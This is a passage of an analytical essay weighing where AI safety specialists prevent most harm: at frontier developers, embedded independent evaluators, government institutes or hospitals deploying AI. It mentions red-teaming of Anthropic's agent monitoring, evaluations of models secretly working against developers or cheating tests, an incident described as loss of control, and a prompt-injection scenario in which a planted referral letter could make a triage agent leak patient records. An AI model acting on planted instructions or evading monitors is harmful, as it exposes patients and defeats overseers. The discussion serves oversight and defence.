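Employees have much more power together than alone. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 for allegedly being dishonest, staff threatened to leave, and he returned and replaced the board. This is a discouraging precedent for safety staff. The threat worked because most of the company joined it, and they did so in support of the man the board no longer trusted.

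A company with many safety-minded employees might respond to the same threat when it is made for a better cause. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post about Anthropic, says that the company wants to keep its staff and so faces strong pressure to appear faithful to their values. The post adds that nobody knows what the company's leaders would do when it matters most. If the pressure is real, crowding has a benefit that the formula above leaves out, since each extra person who would resign over a reckless decision gives the company more reason not to make it. The benefit depends on employees being willing to resign, and the shares they own in the company may make them less willing.

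Leaders can also remove people. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The three said they feared OpenAI was backing away from a promise to give outsiders proper access, but they said this after they were fired, so it can't by itself explain the firings. Whatever the reason, the next investigators will have to work without Korbak, and a good contact inside the company helps a lot when an investigator has six days.

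An insider is most likely to succeed when her employer already wants what she is offering, or at least doesn't mind it. Examples include security and monitoring that catches agents misbehaving without slowing people down much. She is least likely to succeed when she has to persuade the company to give up revenue or its lead. Advocates of concentration often have those harder decisions in mind when they say that decisive events happen at developers, but most of the jobs on offer involve work the employer already wants or accepts.

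### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

Independent evaluators try to learn what a developer's staff know without depending on the developer. Until recently they mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures, and testing the model alone reveals little about those.

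In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic started first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly disagree with them.

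Within three weeks, the arrangement produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust, though they are trusting METR, which doesn't sell Claude, rather than Anthropic. METR also says that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations.

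OpenAI announced its programme a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, each with its own subject to assess. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the projects from the evaluators' side. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the restrictions on all four.

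| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward, and the company's monitoring | A narrower alignment assessment than METR had proposed |
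| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. She said these conversations matter because employees tell investigators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the investigations and the choice of organisations but judged that the terms fell short of what Altman had promised.

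One rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how an evaluator's position differs greatly from an employee's. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo's team over lunch that a monitoring tool has been broken for a month. As Mowshowitz quotes the terms, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. An employee could have had the tool repaired that afternoon, but probably couldn't have told the public anything.

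So far, evaluators have persuaded developers to change their safeguards more readily than their conclusions. In March, METR (2026) reported on an exercise in which an outsider attacked Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents. The exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities. None severely undermined the company's main claims about the risk of sabotage, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey had too small a sample and overly coarse questions. Fixing a flaw in a monitor takes little work, and Anthropic has good reason to do it. Accepting that a risk report doesn't support its conclusion might mean delaying a model, and METR had no power to require that.

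Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that evaluations as a whole may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

Even so, one more evaluator could be worth a lot because there are so few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people can't audit a frontier developer, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack also had too few people. Its three investigators had so much material that they handed most of the analysis to AI agents. A fourth investigator could have checked more of the agents' work, which Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later said was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according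 to Mother Jones.

The supply of people who understand frontier models well enough, and the number of evaluators the companies are willing to host, probably limit these teams more than money does. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If a researcher cost $500,000 a year including computing (an invented figure), this would pay for 142 years of one researcher's work. A seventh evaluator would enlarge METR's team at Anthropic by a sixth, while the same person would enlarge Anthropic's own safety staff by less than 1%, on Glass.ai's count.

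Some evaluators' jobs are less independent than others. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay for evaluation work by Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a developer should assess it. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Someone who takes such a job may do useful research but does little to help the public check what the company says.

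### Government posts

All these arrangements are voluntary, and so is the White House accord that several developers signed in September 2026, which commits them to using outside auditors or evaluators. Experts told Reuters that they worry about the reviewers' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose them. A company can avoid outside evaluation by signing nothing, or end it by declining to renew an agreement after a report it dislikes.

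A government could require developers to give evaluators access, including the careless developers that would never volunteer it. No number of good people at Anthropic can achieve this, which matters when the least careful developer determines the risk. The person who drafts such a rule has to know which records an evaluator needs and which reasons for withholding them are genuine. Civil servants without a technical background would find that difficult.

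The obstacle in government is political will, just as the leaders' will is the obstacle inside a company. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all developers together cause 100 units of harm. The engineer could join a developer responsible for 20 of them and reduce its share by 0.5%, which would prevent 0.1 units. Or she could join a government, where a rule on access would cut the harm from every developer by a tenth, or 10 units in total. She would match her achievement at the developer by making the rule one percentage point more likely. An experienced official in a small team might well do that in a year when ministers want to act, but would have almost no chance in a year when they don't. The government post is therefore riskier than the security job, which achieves something most years, but it could prevent far more harm.

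The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do much of the technical work for governments. 80,000 Hours considers them among the best alternatives to working at a frontier developer. Their lower pay is a reason for someone willing to accept it to work there. If she turns down a developer, it can offer the next candidate more money, whereas an institute with a fixed pay scale may be unable to fill the post without her.

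Courts are another route. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its safety practices. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Lawyers arguing such a case need someone who can read an agent's records and tell a dangerous failure from an ordinary software fault. A lawsuit, like a subpoena, can bring out documents that a visiting evaluator would never see, but it usually comes after the harm and may take years.

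The order in which someone takes these jobs can matter as much as which one she prefers. A few years at a developer would teach the engineer things no institute could. But most of her pay might be in shares, and 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still has a stake in a company they oversee. Anthropic itself says that its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. If she might want the government job later, she should find out before joining the developer how soon she could sell her shares.

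## What safety staff can change at a deploying organisation

If the misallocation argument is right, the security engineer will prevent less harm at the hospital group than at the developer or the government institute. Delcourt's case for the hospital draws on research into industrial accidents and financial crises. He argues that safety exists only while a system is in operation, that organisations under pressure drift towards unsafe practice, and that failures spread between connected institutions. He also draws on banking rules to argue that a model's risk arises where people use it, so the people who control that risk have to be there too.

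The researchers he cites were writing about factories, ferries, aircraft and banks, and their work supports a weaker conclusion than his.

### What the accident research supports

Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, argues that many modern accidents come from interactions between parts that all work as intended, though most accident reports look for a broken part or a human mistake. Her examples include the losses of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander. *System safety engineering* (2014), a blog post about her work, quotes her summary: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". A triage model that does well in its developer's tests could likewise hurt patients once a hospital connects it to out-of-date records.

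Delcourt's claim that safety exists only in operation goes further than Leveson does. In a passage quoted in *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), Leveson blames accidents on weak control at every level of development and operations. She also writes that operators are often "at the mercy of the design of the automation they use", and that many accidents blamed on them came from flawed design.

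One of Leveson's cases is the American Airlines jet that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which his chart labelled R, so he typed R into the flight computer. In the computer, R meant a beacon near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the mistake, each sufficient on its own. Three concern the airline's crew or training. The other four concern the computer's design, its mismatch with the chart, the supplier's failure to warn airlines, and the lack of an international standard. A good safety officer at the airline could have warned its pilots about duplicate codes, while the designers could have removed the hazard for every airline. Leveson wants all of these problems fixed, and we can't tell from her theory where the next safety engineer would do the most good.

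The argument about drift comes from Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how workers look for easier ways to do their jobs while managers push for lower costs. These pressures move everyday practice towards the point where accidents happen, without anyone deciding to be unsafe. Having several layers of protection can hide this drift. If a nurse skips a check and another safeguard catches the error, nobody notices that a layer is missing.

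This supports Delcourt's fear that hospitals will gradually supervise their AI less. But he also infers that only people with local competence can detect the drift, and Rasmussen's main example suggests otherwise. When a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable had each been making sensible savings in their own work. Rasmussen concludes that individual decision makers in such a system can't see all of it. A hospital's safety officer would see more than any one nurse, but she wouldn't see what the supplier had changed or what was going wrong at other hospitals.

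Rasmussen proposes showing workers where the limits of safe operation are and letting them practise coping near those limits. He thinks that when regulators set goals and leave companies to work out the details, safety becomes part of ordinary decisions and a separate safety organisation becomes obsolete. This is a stronger argument for training ordinary managers and engineers, as Delcourt proposes, than for hiring a specialist.

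Rasmussen also distinguishes hazards by how often they cause accidents and how bad the accidents are. Companies can reduce common injuries by counting them and changing what causes them. They can't do this with nuclear meltdowns, because even one is unacceptable, so designers have to predict how one might happen and build in independent protections beforehand. Delcourt compares AI incidents to Heinrich's safety pyramid, in which a few fatal accidents rest on hundreds of minor ones and thousands of near misses. He points out that the many AI incidents at the bottom happen where people use AI. But if the worst AI accidents are more like a meltdown than a factory injury, a hospital could remove most of its everyday faults and leave the chance of a catastrophe unchanged.

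### Whether failures would spread like bank failures

Delcourt's third source, *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015), models banks that lend to one another. A simplified version with invented numbers shows its main result. Ten banks can each absorb a loss of 10, and one of them fails to repay 45. If it owes the money equally to the other nine, each loses 5 and they all survive. If the banks instead form a ring, with each owing everything to the next, the first creditor loses 45 and fails, passing on a loss of 35. Losses of 35, 25 and 15 then bring down three more banks before another absorbs the last 5. Dense connections are therefore safer when the shock is small.

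If the first bank instead fails to repay 180, the other nine share the loss equally, lose 20 each, and all fail. Lending among all ten banks therefore protects them from a small shock but spreads a large one. If the banks had lent only within two separate groups of five, the second group would have survived.

Delcourt expects the same of organisations that share AI models, suppliers and data. His warning is reasonable, but the mechanism is often different. If a popular model stops working, every hospital that relies on it is in trouble at once because they share a supplier, not because one hospital's failure caused another's. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that the effect of a network depends on how its members affect one another. They contrast the banks in their model with earlier models of industries that supply each other, in which it mattered how unequal the connections were but not how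 dense they were.

Thousands of deployers depend on a few AI developers and cloud companies, so the network argument is at least as good a reason to put safety staff at those few companies as at the deployers. A hospital can still usefully make sure it can work without the model for a few days, but that takes a competent manager with a plan more than a rare specialist.

### One triage tool from purchase to withdrawal

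Suppose the engineer joins the hospital group just as it decides to buy an AI tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency.

Before the group signs anything, she can ask which patients the supplier tested the tool on, insist on notice before the supplier changes the underlying model, and negotiate the right to keep an older version while the hospital tests the new one. The group has most of its bargaining power at this stage, because it can still refuse to buy.

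A buyer can lose a lot by not knowing what to ask for. In April 2025, Leveson and Stephen Powell reported on the US Department of Veterans Affairs' new patient-record system, bought from Oracle Cerner. According to the summary published by MIT, the procurement excluded clinical experts and lacked clear requirements. The system's clinical data dictionary had a defect rate of 39%, its usability flaws contributed to patient harm and deaths, and its estimated cost rose from $16 billion to $50 billion. The system wasn't an AI triage tool, and one failed project can't show that involving clinicians would have saved it.

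Next, the hospital connects the tool to its own systems, so that the tool's agent can read referral letters and look up patients' histories. If the agent can search 400,000 records and send email, a single letter with planted instructions might expose all of them. The engineer limits the agent to the record of the patient being seen and blocks outgoing email, so the same attack exposes one record at most and can't easily send it out. The developer could not have set these limits, because it doesn't know which records a triage nurse needs.

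Before the tool affects anyone's care, she has it rank patients silently for a few weeks and compares its rankings with the nurses'. This catches faults specific to the hospital, such as a local abbreviation the model misreads.

Some local faults take much longer to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of the hospital's 200 daily emergency patients belong to a group whose symptoms the tool tends to misjudge. One in 20 patients in this group needs immediate treatment, which is one every two days. The tool fails to flag 10% of urgent patients in general but 20% in this group. The engineer needs about 70 urgent patients from the group to have a good chance of distinguishing this from bad luck, and that takes nearly five months. By then the tool has missed about 14 of them, roughly seven more than it would have at the usual rate.

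A supplier that pooled the records of 20 such hospitals would have its 70 patients in a week. But the hospitals would have to record and report which patients turned out to be urgent, and someone at each hospital would have to make sure that happened. An alert nurse might also spot the pattern first. For faults like this, the most valuable arrangement is probably a careful person at each hospital, who needn't be an AI specialist, and a good analyst at the supplier.

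Once the tool is live, the engineer can watch for changes in how staff use it. The hospital's rules require a nurse to review every ranking. On busy nights the nurses start approving rankings without reading them, and the average review falls from 40 seconds to four. The supplier's records may show only that a nurse approved each ranking. The engineer can see how long each review took and can insert a few wrong rankings to check whether the nurses notice.

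Another report on the Veterans Affairs hospitals suggests that somebody should have this job. In *System Safety for Health Information Technology* (2025), Thomas, Kim, Harrington and Leveson examined software that helps clinicians make decisions. They found that staff received feedback late or didn't use it, that monitoring began only after something had gone wrong, and that nobody was responsible for the clinical rules built into the software. They recommended new oversight roles, more resources and better coordination with suppliers. They analysed how the system could fail, but didn't measure whether filling the new roles reduced harm to patients.

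The engineer can switch the tool off if it becomes dangerous, provided she has the authority and the hospital has another way to rank patients. If the hospital has cut its triage nurses, withdrawing a bad tool might hurt more patients than keeping it. She should therefore make sure nurses still rank some patients themselves every week.

She also can't see some dangers from the hospital. She can find out that the model misjudges some patients, but she can't tell whether its training is the cause, and she can't retrain it. If the model behaves badly only in a rare situation that she never thinks to test, it will pass her checks. She can't know what the developer does with its unreleased models or whether someone has stolen their weights. The limits she has set will contain a misbehaving model inside the hospital, but copies of it will be running in thousands of other places with different limits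 or none.

### What the Sinch survey shows

*The AI Production Paradox* (2026) gives figures on AI failures at deployers, though its publisher, Sinch, has a commercial interest in the subject. Of the organisations that had deployed AI agents to deal with customers by chat, email or phone, 74% had at some point shut one down or gone back to an earlier arrangement (a "rollback"). The figure was 81% among those that described their guardrails as fully mature.

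According to a Sinch press release (2026), the survey covered 2,527 senior decision makers in ten countries in January and February, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. An independent panel company recruited them. About 62% of their organisations used agents, so the rollback figures come from roughly 1,570 answers. The most common cause of rollbacks was exposure of customers' personal data (31%), followed by hallucination, where an AI states something false as fact (22%).

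Delcourt thinks the 81% is a sign of better supervision, because mature organisations can see failures that others miss and have the authority to roll systems back. Sinch offers the same explanation and has a little evidence for it. Technical leaders reported rollbacks more often than business leaders (77% against 69%), which suggests that senior managers never hear about many failures.

This reading may be right, but there are at least three others. Organisations with mature guardrails may simply use more agents, which gives them more chances to withdraw one. The average organisation in the survey used agents in 3.3 channels, such as email and web chat. Suppose that each channel has a one-in-three chance of a rollback, independently of the others. Then the chance of at least one rollback is

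1 − (2/3)^3.3 ≈ 74%

With 4.1 channels the figure is 81%, so less than one extra channel per organisation would explain the whole difference, even if everyone were equally good at noticing failures.

The causation could also run backwards. A company that rolled back an agent for leaking customers' data has a strong reason to improve its guardrails, and might truthfully describe them as mature by the time of the survey. Respondents reported whether their organisation had ever rolled back an agent, so the earlier rollback would count against guardrails introduced after it. Or the guardrails may not work very well. Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, argues in the press release that if governance were the fix, the most mature teams would roll back less. A few paragraphs later, he says that their higher rate reflects better monitoring. These claims are hard to reconcile unless better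 monitoring finds many more faults than better governance prevents.

Rollback rates also vary for reasons that have little to do with guardrails. Sinch reports rates of 63% in North America and 83% in Asia-Pacific, a 20-point gap that is almost three times the seven-point gap between mature organisations and the average. Regional differences don't explain the smaller gap, because Sinch reports that mature organisations have higher rates within regions too, but they should make us cautious about reading much into it.

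Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, concludes that satisfaction with such infrastructure is the best predictor of success with AI. It bases this on a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction and an organisation's confidence in its deployment, but reports on the same page that confidence isn't associated with fewer failures.

Even a perfect survey of rollbacks would not measure how much harm safety staff prevent. It would count an agent rolled back for leaking thousands of medical records the same as one rolled back because nobody could audit its answers. Delcourt can conclude from Sinch only that a low rollback rate doesn't prove that an organisation's AI is safe.

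### Evidence on staffing and harm

Surveys of governance staffing have a similar limitation. Delcourt cites figures showing that 70% of banks and other financial firms already use AI agents to some extent, while fewer than 12% consider their AI governance well defined and adequately resourced. He also cites an IBM survey in which 26% of companies had a chief AI officer, up from about 11% two years earlier. In these surveys, as in those by the privacy association IAPP, organisations report what posts and policies they have. Delcourt recognises that a chief AI officer may spend most of the week trying to speed up AI adoption.

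None of these surveys, and neither of the reports on Veterans Affairs, shows that safety staff at a deployer lead to fewer serious harms. The staff may still help, but the effect would be hard to detect because serious harms are fairly rare at any one hospital, many go unreported, and most of the posts are new. The claim that the hospital job would save many lives relies on examples such as the triage tool, where each step is plausible but nobody has measured the result.

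A hospital group could measure what AI safety officers change. If it plans to appoint them at 20 hospitals over two years, it could choose at random which ten hospitals get theirs first. Independent doctors could then review a sample of patients at all 20 and count how many the tool had ranked wrongly and how many came to harm. Using the same reviewers everywhere would keep a hospital from appearing more dangerous merely because its safety officer was good at finding faults. The trial would reveal little about catastrophes, but it would settle much of the argument about ordinary harm.

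### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so a hospital in the EU that uses the tool will have the monitoring and oversight duties of Article 26 whether or not such evidence exists. The people who oversee the tool need competence, training and authority, and the hospital must follow the supplier's instructions and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that the tool puts people at risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the tool and inform the supplier and the authorities.

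These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. A triage tool might belong to both groups, so the hospital would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

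Article 26 requires the people who oversee the tool to be competent, but not to be specialists. An experienced triage nurse who has learned how the tool fails and is allowed to overrule it could well meet the requirement. The Act therefore supports having somebody competent at every deployer, but it doesn't show that the engineer should choose the hospital over the developer.

### How many people Delcourt would hire

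The triage tool reaches 200 patients a day, or about 1,400 a week, which puts the hospital on the middle step of Delcourt's staffing ladder. That step requires a named team and full-time staff. If the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, it moves to the top step and needs three independent functions.

The number of people affected is easy to count but is a poor guide to danger. A rural hospital that uses AI to rank 900 emergency patients a week would need only one part-time owner, unless it too counted as critical infrastructure. A shop whose chatbot gives its opening hours to two million people a week would need three independent functions. The Act avoids this problem by classifying systems by purpose, so triage is high-risk at a hospital of any size. A sensible ladder would be based first on the worst thing the system could do to one person, then on how many people it reaches.

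It is also unclear how many people the ladder would need in total. Delcourt notes that companies typically have 1 to 1.5 cybersecurity staff per 100 employees, with poor results, and he expects AI safety and security to need at least as many. At one per 100, a thousand companies with a thousand employees each would need 10,000 people, about nine times the 1,100 McAleese counted in the whole AI safety field. Nearly all of them would have to come from the companies' existing staff. This is already happening to some extent, since Sinch found that 84% of the engineering teams working on customer agents spend at least half their time on guardrails and other safety controls.

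Delcourt's programme is less of a threat to the developers than it first appears, because it has so many posts to fill. If the field's specialists could fill only a tenth of them, the programme's success would depend on how well deployers train the people who fill the rest. A specialist who writes a good course for hospital risk officers might then achieve more for deployers than one who joins a single hospital.

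### The concession on mass-casualty capabilities

Delcourt makes one large exception, for models that could help someone kill very many people. For these models, he relies on developers to test for dangerous abilities and train their models to refuse, and he calls the case for concentration "not just defensible but mandatory". He says the rest of his argument is unchanged.

That depends on how much of the total harm the exception covers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that a disaster of this kind kills ten million people in the next ten years. The expected loss is 100,000 lives. If the engineer would save one life a year at the hospital, or ten over the decade, she would have to reduce the risk of the disaster by one part in 10,000 to do as much good at the developer.

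On the curve from the earlier worked example, the next person removes 1/(k + n) of the remaining harm, where n is the number of staff and k is the number needed to halve the harm. If k is 200 and developers have 700 safety staff, the engineer removes 1/900 of the remaining harm. This saves an expected 111 lives or so, eleven times as many as at the hospital. The result is sensitive to each of these guesses, but it shows why a small exception in Delcourt's essay can determine where the engineer should work.

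Delcourt can resist this conclusion because he gives less weight to long-term catastrophes, on the grounds that people have so little control over the future. If he discounts them by more than eleven to one, the hospital is the better choice. The disagreement is about how much a small chance of preventing a disaster is worth compared with a good chance of saving a few patients, and more data on hospitals won't resolve it.

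He also doubts that developers will solve the problem, however many talented people they hire, unless they stop building more advanced models. If he is right, the engineer would achieve almost nothing by joining a developer. But that is a reason to choose the hospital only if posts in government and at independent evaluators are nearly useless too.

Given this concession, most of the third premise holds for people who could help prevent mass-casualty risks. The engineer is one of them, because no hospital can keep thieves away from a dangerous model's weights. Much less of the premise holds for a hospital risk officer who knows how triage works and could learn to supervise an AI tool in a year. She would probably make little difference to a developer's defences against biological weapons, but she could help the patients whom the tool misjudges.

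## What other fields show about concentrating or spreading scarce experts

Delcourt thinks his strongest evidence is that people have already had this argument about other dangerous technologies. He lists cybersecurity, banking, aviation, car making, medicines, medical devices and nuclear power, and argues that in each, society concluded that the organisations operating the technology need their own safety staff. By the same reasoning, he says, a hospital shouldn't leave safety to OpenAI, just as an airline can't leave it to Boeing.

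The pattern is real, but these industries also have strict safety requirements for makers, and regulators who can ground a fleet or withdraw a drug. They show that mature fields rely on competence among operators as well as among makers and regulators, and hardly anyone in the AI debate denies that both are needed. These industries would be evidence against concentration only if operators had hired people whom the makers or regulators badly needed, and the public had been safer as a result.

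### Banking's model guidance and airline safety rules

Delcourt relies most on SR 11-7, guidance that American bank regulators issued in April 2011 on the statistical models banks use, for example to decide who gets a loan. The guidance made each bank responsible for the models it used, even those it had bought. The roles of owner, validator and internal auditor on Delcourt's staffing ladder come from SR 11-7.

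The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, before Delcourt's essay appeared. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another bank regulator, says that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that examiners won't criticise a bank for departing from it. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but plan to ask for information about how banks use them. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers must now sort out many of AI's problems themselves.

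The new guidance weakens the claim that banking has settled the question. After fifteen years the regulators chose a looser approach, and they haven't yet decided what to recommend for the systems Delcourt is worried about. The guidance still covers validation, monitoring and products bought from suppliers, so it doesn't show that banks can do without validators.

There is also no good evidence that SR 11-7 made banks safer. Regulators issued it while they were raising capital requirements and introducing regular stress tests, so nobody can tell how much model validators contributed to the banks' later stability.

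Airlines are a better example for Delcourt because their duty is legal. Since 2018, American airlines have had to run a safety management system, in which a named executive is accountable for safety and staff look for hazards, collect reports and check whether their remedies work. But the effect on accidents is hard to see. American airlines had no crash with dozens of deaths between February 2009 and January 2025, but more than half of that period came before the 2018 deadline. Some airlines had adopted such systems voluntarily before then, which may have helped, though crashes were already too rare to tell.

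The Boeing 737 MAX also shows how much operators depend on the maker. Boeing gave the aircraft software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and left the software out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Before the first crash, an airline's safety staff could hardly have managed a hazard that Boeing hadn't told them about. In 2024 the US aviation regulator issued a rule extending the safety management duty to aircraft makers, which already had to show that their designs were safe.

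Neither industry had to choose between placing experts with operators and placing them with makers under the conditions that advocates of concentration fear. American airlines had three years to comply with their rule and could train pilots and mechanics as safety managers without taking anyone from Boeing's design team.

### Where bank supervisors did the most good

Bank supervisors were in short supply, and economists have estimated what happened when they moved from one group of banks to another. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) used records of the hours Federal Reserve staff spent each year from 1998 to 2014 on about 770 bank holding companies (companies that own banks), all with at least $1 billion in assets.

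Comparing supervisory hours with bank failures is misleading because supervisors spend more time on banks in trouble. They rate banks from 1 (the best) to 5. A bank rated 3 gets nearly four times as many hours as a bank of the same size rated 1, and is also more likely to fail. This higher risk masks the benefit of the extra hours, so supervision appears to achieve nothing in a simple comparison.

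Eisenbach and colleagues therefore looked for differences in hours that had nothing to do with a bank's own health, and found three:

- **Trouble at neighbouring banks.** Each of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts has its own supervisors, so a bank gets fewer hours when other banks in its district need more.
- **Local rank.** The largest banks in a district get about 86% more hours than banks of the same size and rating that happen to be in a district with bigger ones.
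- **The examination timetable.** Small, simple banks with good ratings need an examination only every two years, so they tend to get fewer hours in the year after one.

Using all three, they estimate that doubling the hours spent on a bank lowers its chance of severe stress in the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. Severe stress means failure or a rating of 4 or 5. The effect is about 8 points for banks rated 3 or worse and close to zero for banks with the best rating.

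This resembles the choice between a careful AI developer and a careless one. An extra hour of supervision at a sound bank achieves almost nothing, yet supervisors spent more time on sound banks than they would have if they had only wanted to minimise failures. But a supervisor can restrict a troubled bank's growth or make it sell assets, while a safety researcher at a careless developer usually can't force her employer to act. The comparison fits the engineer's government job better, provided her government acquires similar powers.

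After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half. Adjusted for bank size and rating, supervisory hours at banks with at least $10 billion in assets rose by about 90%, while hours at smaller banks fell by more than 20%. Eisenbach (2016) wrote in a blog post that when a crisis demands more supervision, supervisors take hours from small banks but not from large ones.

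To see what this shift did, the economists used their model to calculate each bank's risk if it had not happened, with the total hours in each district unchanged. The difference is the effect of the shift:

| Banks | Effect of the shift on the yearly chance of severe stress |
|---|---|
| Under $10 billion in assets | Up 1.10 percentage points |
| $10 billion or more | Down 0.12 points |
| All banks, counted equally | Up 0.88 points |
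| All banks, weighted by size | Up 0.02 points |

The shift was a misallocation if every bank counts equally, but it made almost no difference if banks are weighted by size. On these figures, it lowered expected harm if severe stress at a large bank does at least 1.6 times as much damage per dollar of assets as at a small one. That is easy to believe, since the failure of a very large bank can bring down others. Eisenbach and colleagues don't say which weighting is right, because that depends on what society most wants to avoid.

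AI has the same problem in a more extreme form. Counting AI incidents is like counting every bank equally, and moving specialists from hospitals to frontier developers could well raise that count. The move might still reduce expected harm if a failure at a developer could be thousands of times as bad as one at a hospital. We can't infer from the bank study whether it would, because the study measured how much supervision helped at both large and small banks, and nobody has measured how much safety specialists help at either AI developers or the organisations that deploy AI.

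Another finding favours concentration more directly. A bank that is 10% larger needs only about 6% more hours of supervision to get the same protection. Large banks therefore need fewer hours for their size, much as one security team at a developer can protect a model that thousands of organisations use.

Concentration also has drawbacks that the model may leave out. The economists estimate that sharing supervisors across all twelve districts according to need would lower the size-weighted chance of severe stress by 0.24 points. The estimate assumes that an examiner from Boston would do as well in Dallas. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), a working paper from the European Central Bank, warns that central supervisors may be less specialised than local ones and more distant from the banks they oversee. An AI specialist at a developer is similarly distant from a hospital's triage nurses.

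The study also shows that a shortage can take years to ease. The Federal Reserve hired more supervisors after the crisis, but banks' problems grew faster, and the shortage didn't ease to its 2006 level until 2014. The study estimates that if the Fed had had its 2014 staff in 2007, bank distress over the following years would have been about 10% lower. It also cites earlier research showing that regulators lose more staff to private firms when the economy is doing well, so the supply of supervisors can shrink just before a crisis.

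These estimates have weaknesses. Supervisors assign the ratings that partly define severe stress, so extra hours might change a bank's rating more than its condition. The study also finds an effect on bank failures, which don't have this problem, but that finding is based on few cases because only about 0.5% of banks failed in an average year. The estimates for the shift come from a model of how supervisors divide their time, not from an experiment.

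### Stroke care in London and Manchester

In 2010 London and Greater Manchester both reorganised their stroke care. Ambulances had previously taken patients to the nearest emergency department. In London, 30 hospitals had provided acute stroke care, but now all patients went to one of eight specialist units for up to 72 hours. These units had stroke teams and brain scanners available day and night. Greater Manchester set up three units but sent them only the patients who arrived within four hours of their first symptoms, and two of them admitted patients only during the day on weekdays. Everyone else went to one of ten district centres.

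*Impact of centralising acute stroke services in English metropolitan areas on mortality* (Morris, Hunter and colleagues, 2014) compared both cities with the rest of England, using the records of 258,915 patients and adjusting for factors such as age, type of stroke and other illnesses. In London, the share of patients who died within 90 days fell by 1.1 percentage points more than in the rest of the country, equivalent to 168 fewer deaths in 21 months (plausible range 19 to 316). In Manchester, deaths fell no faster than elsewhere, but the average hospital stay became two days shorter than it would otherwise have been.

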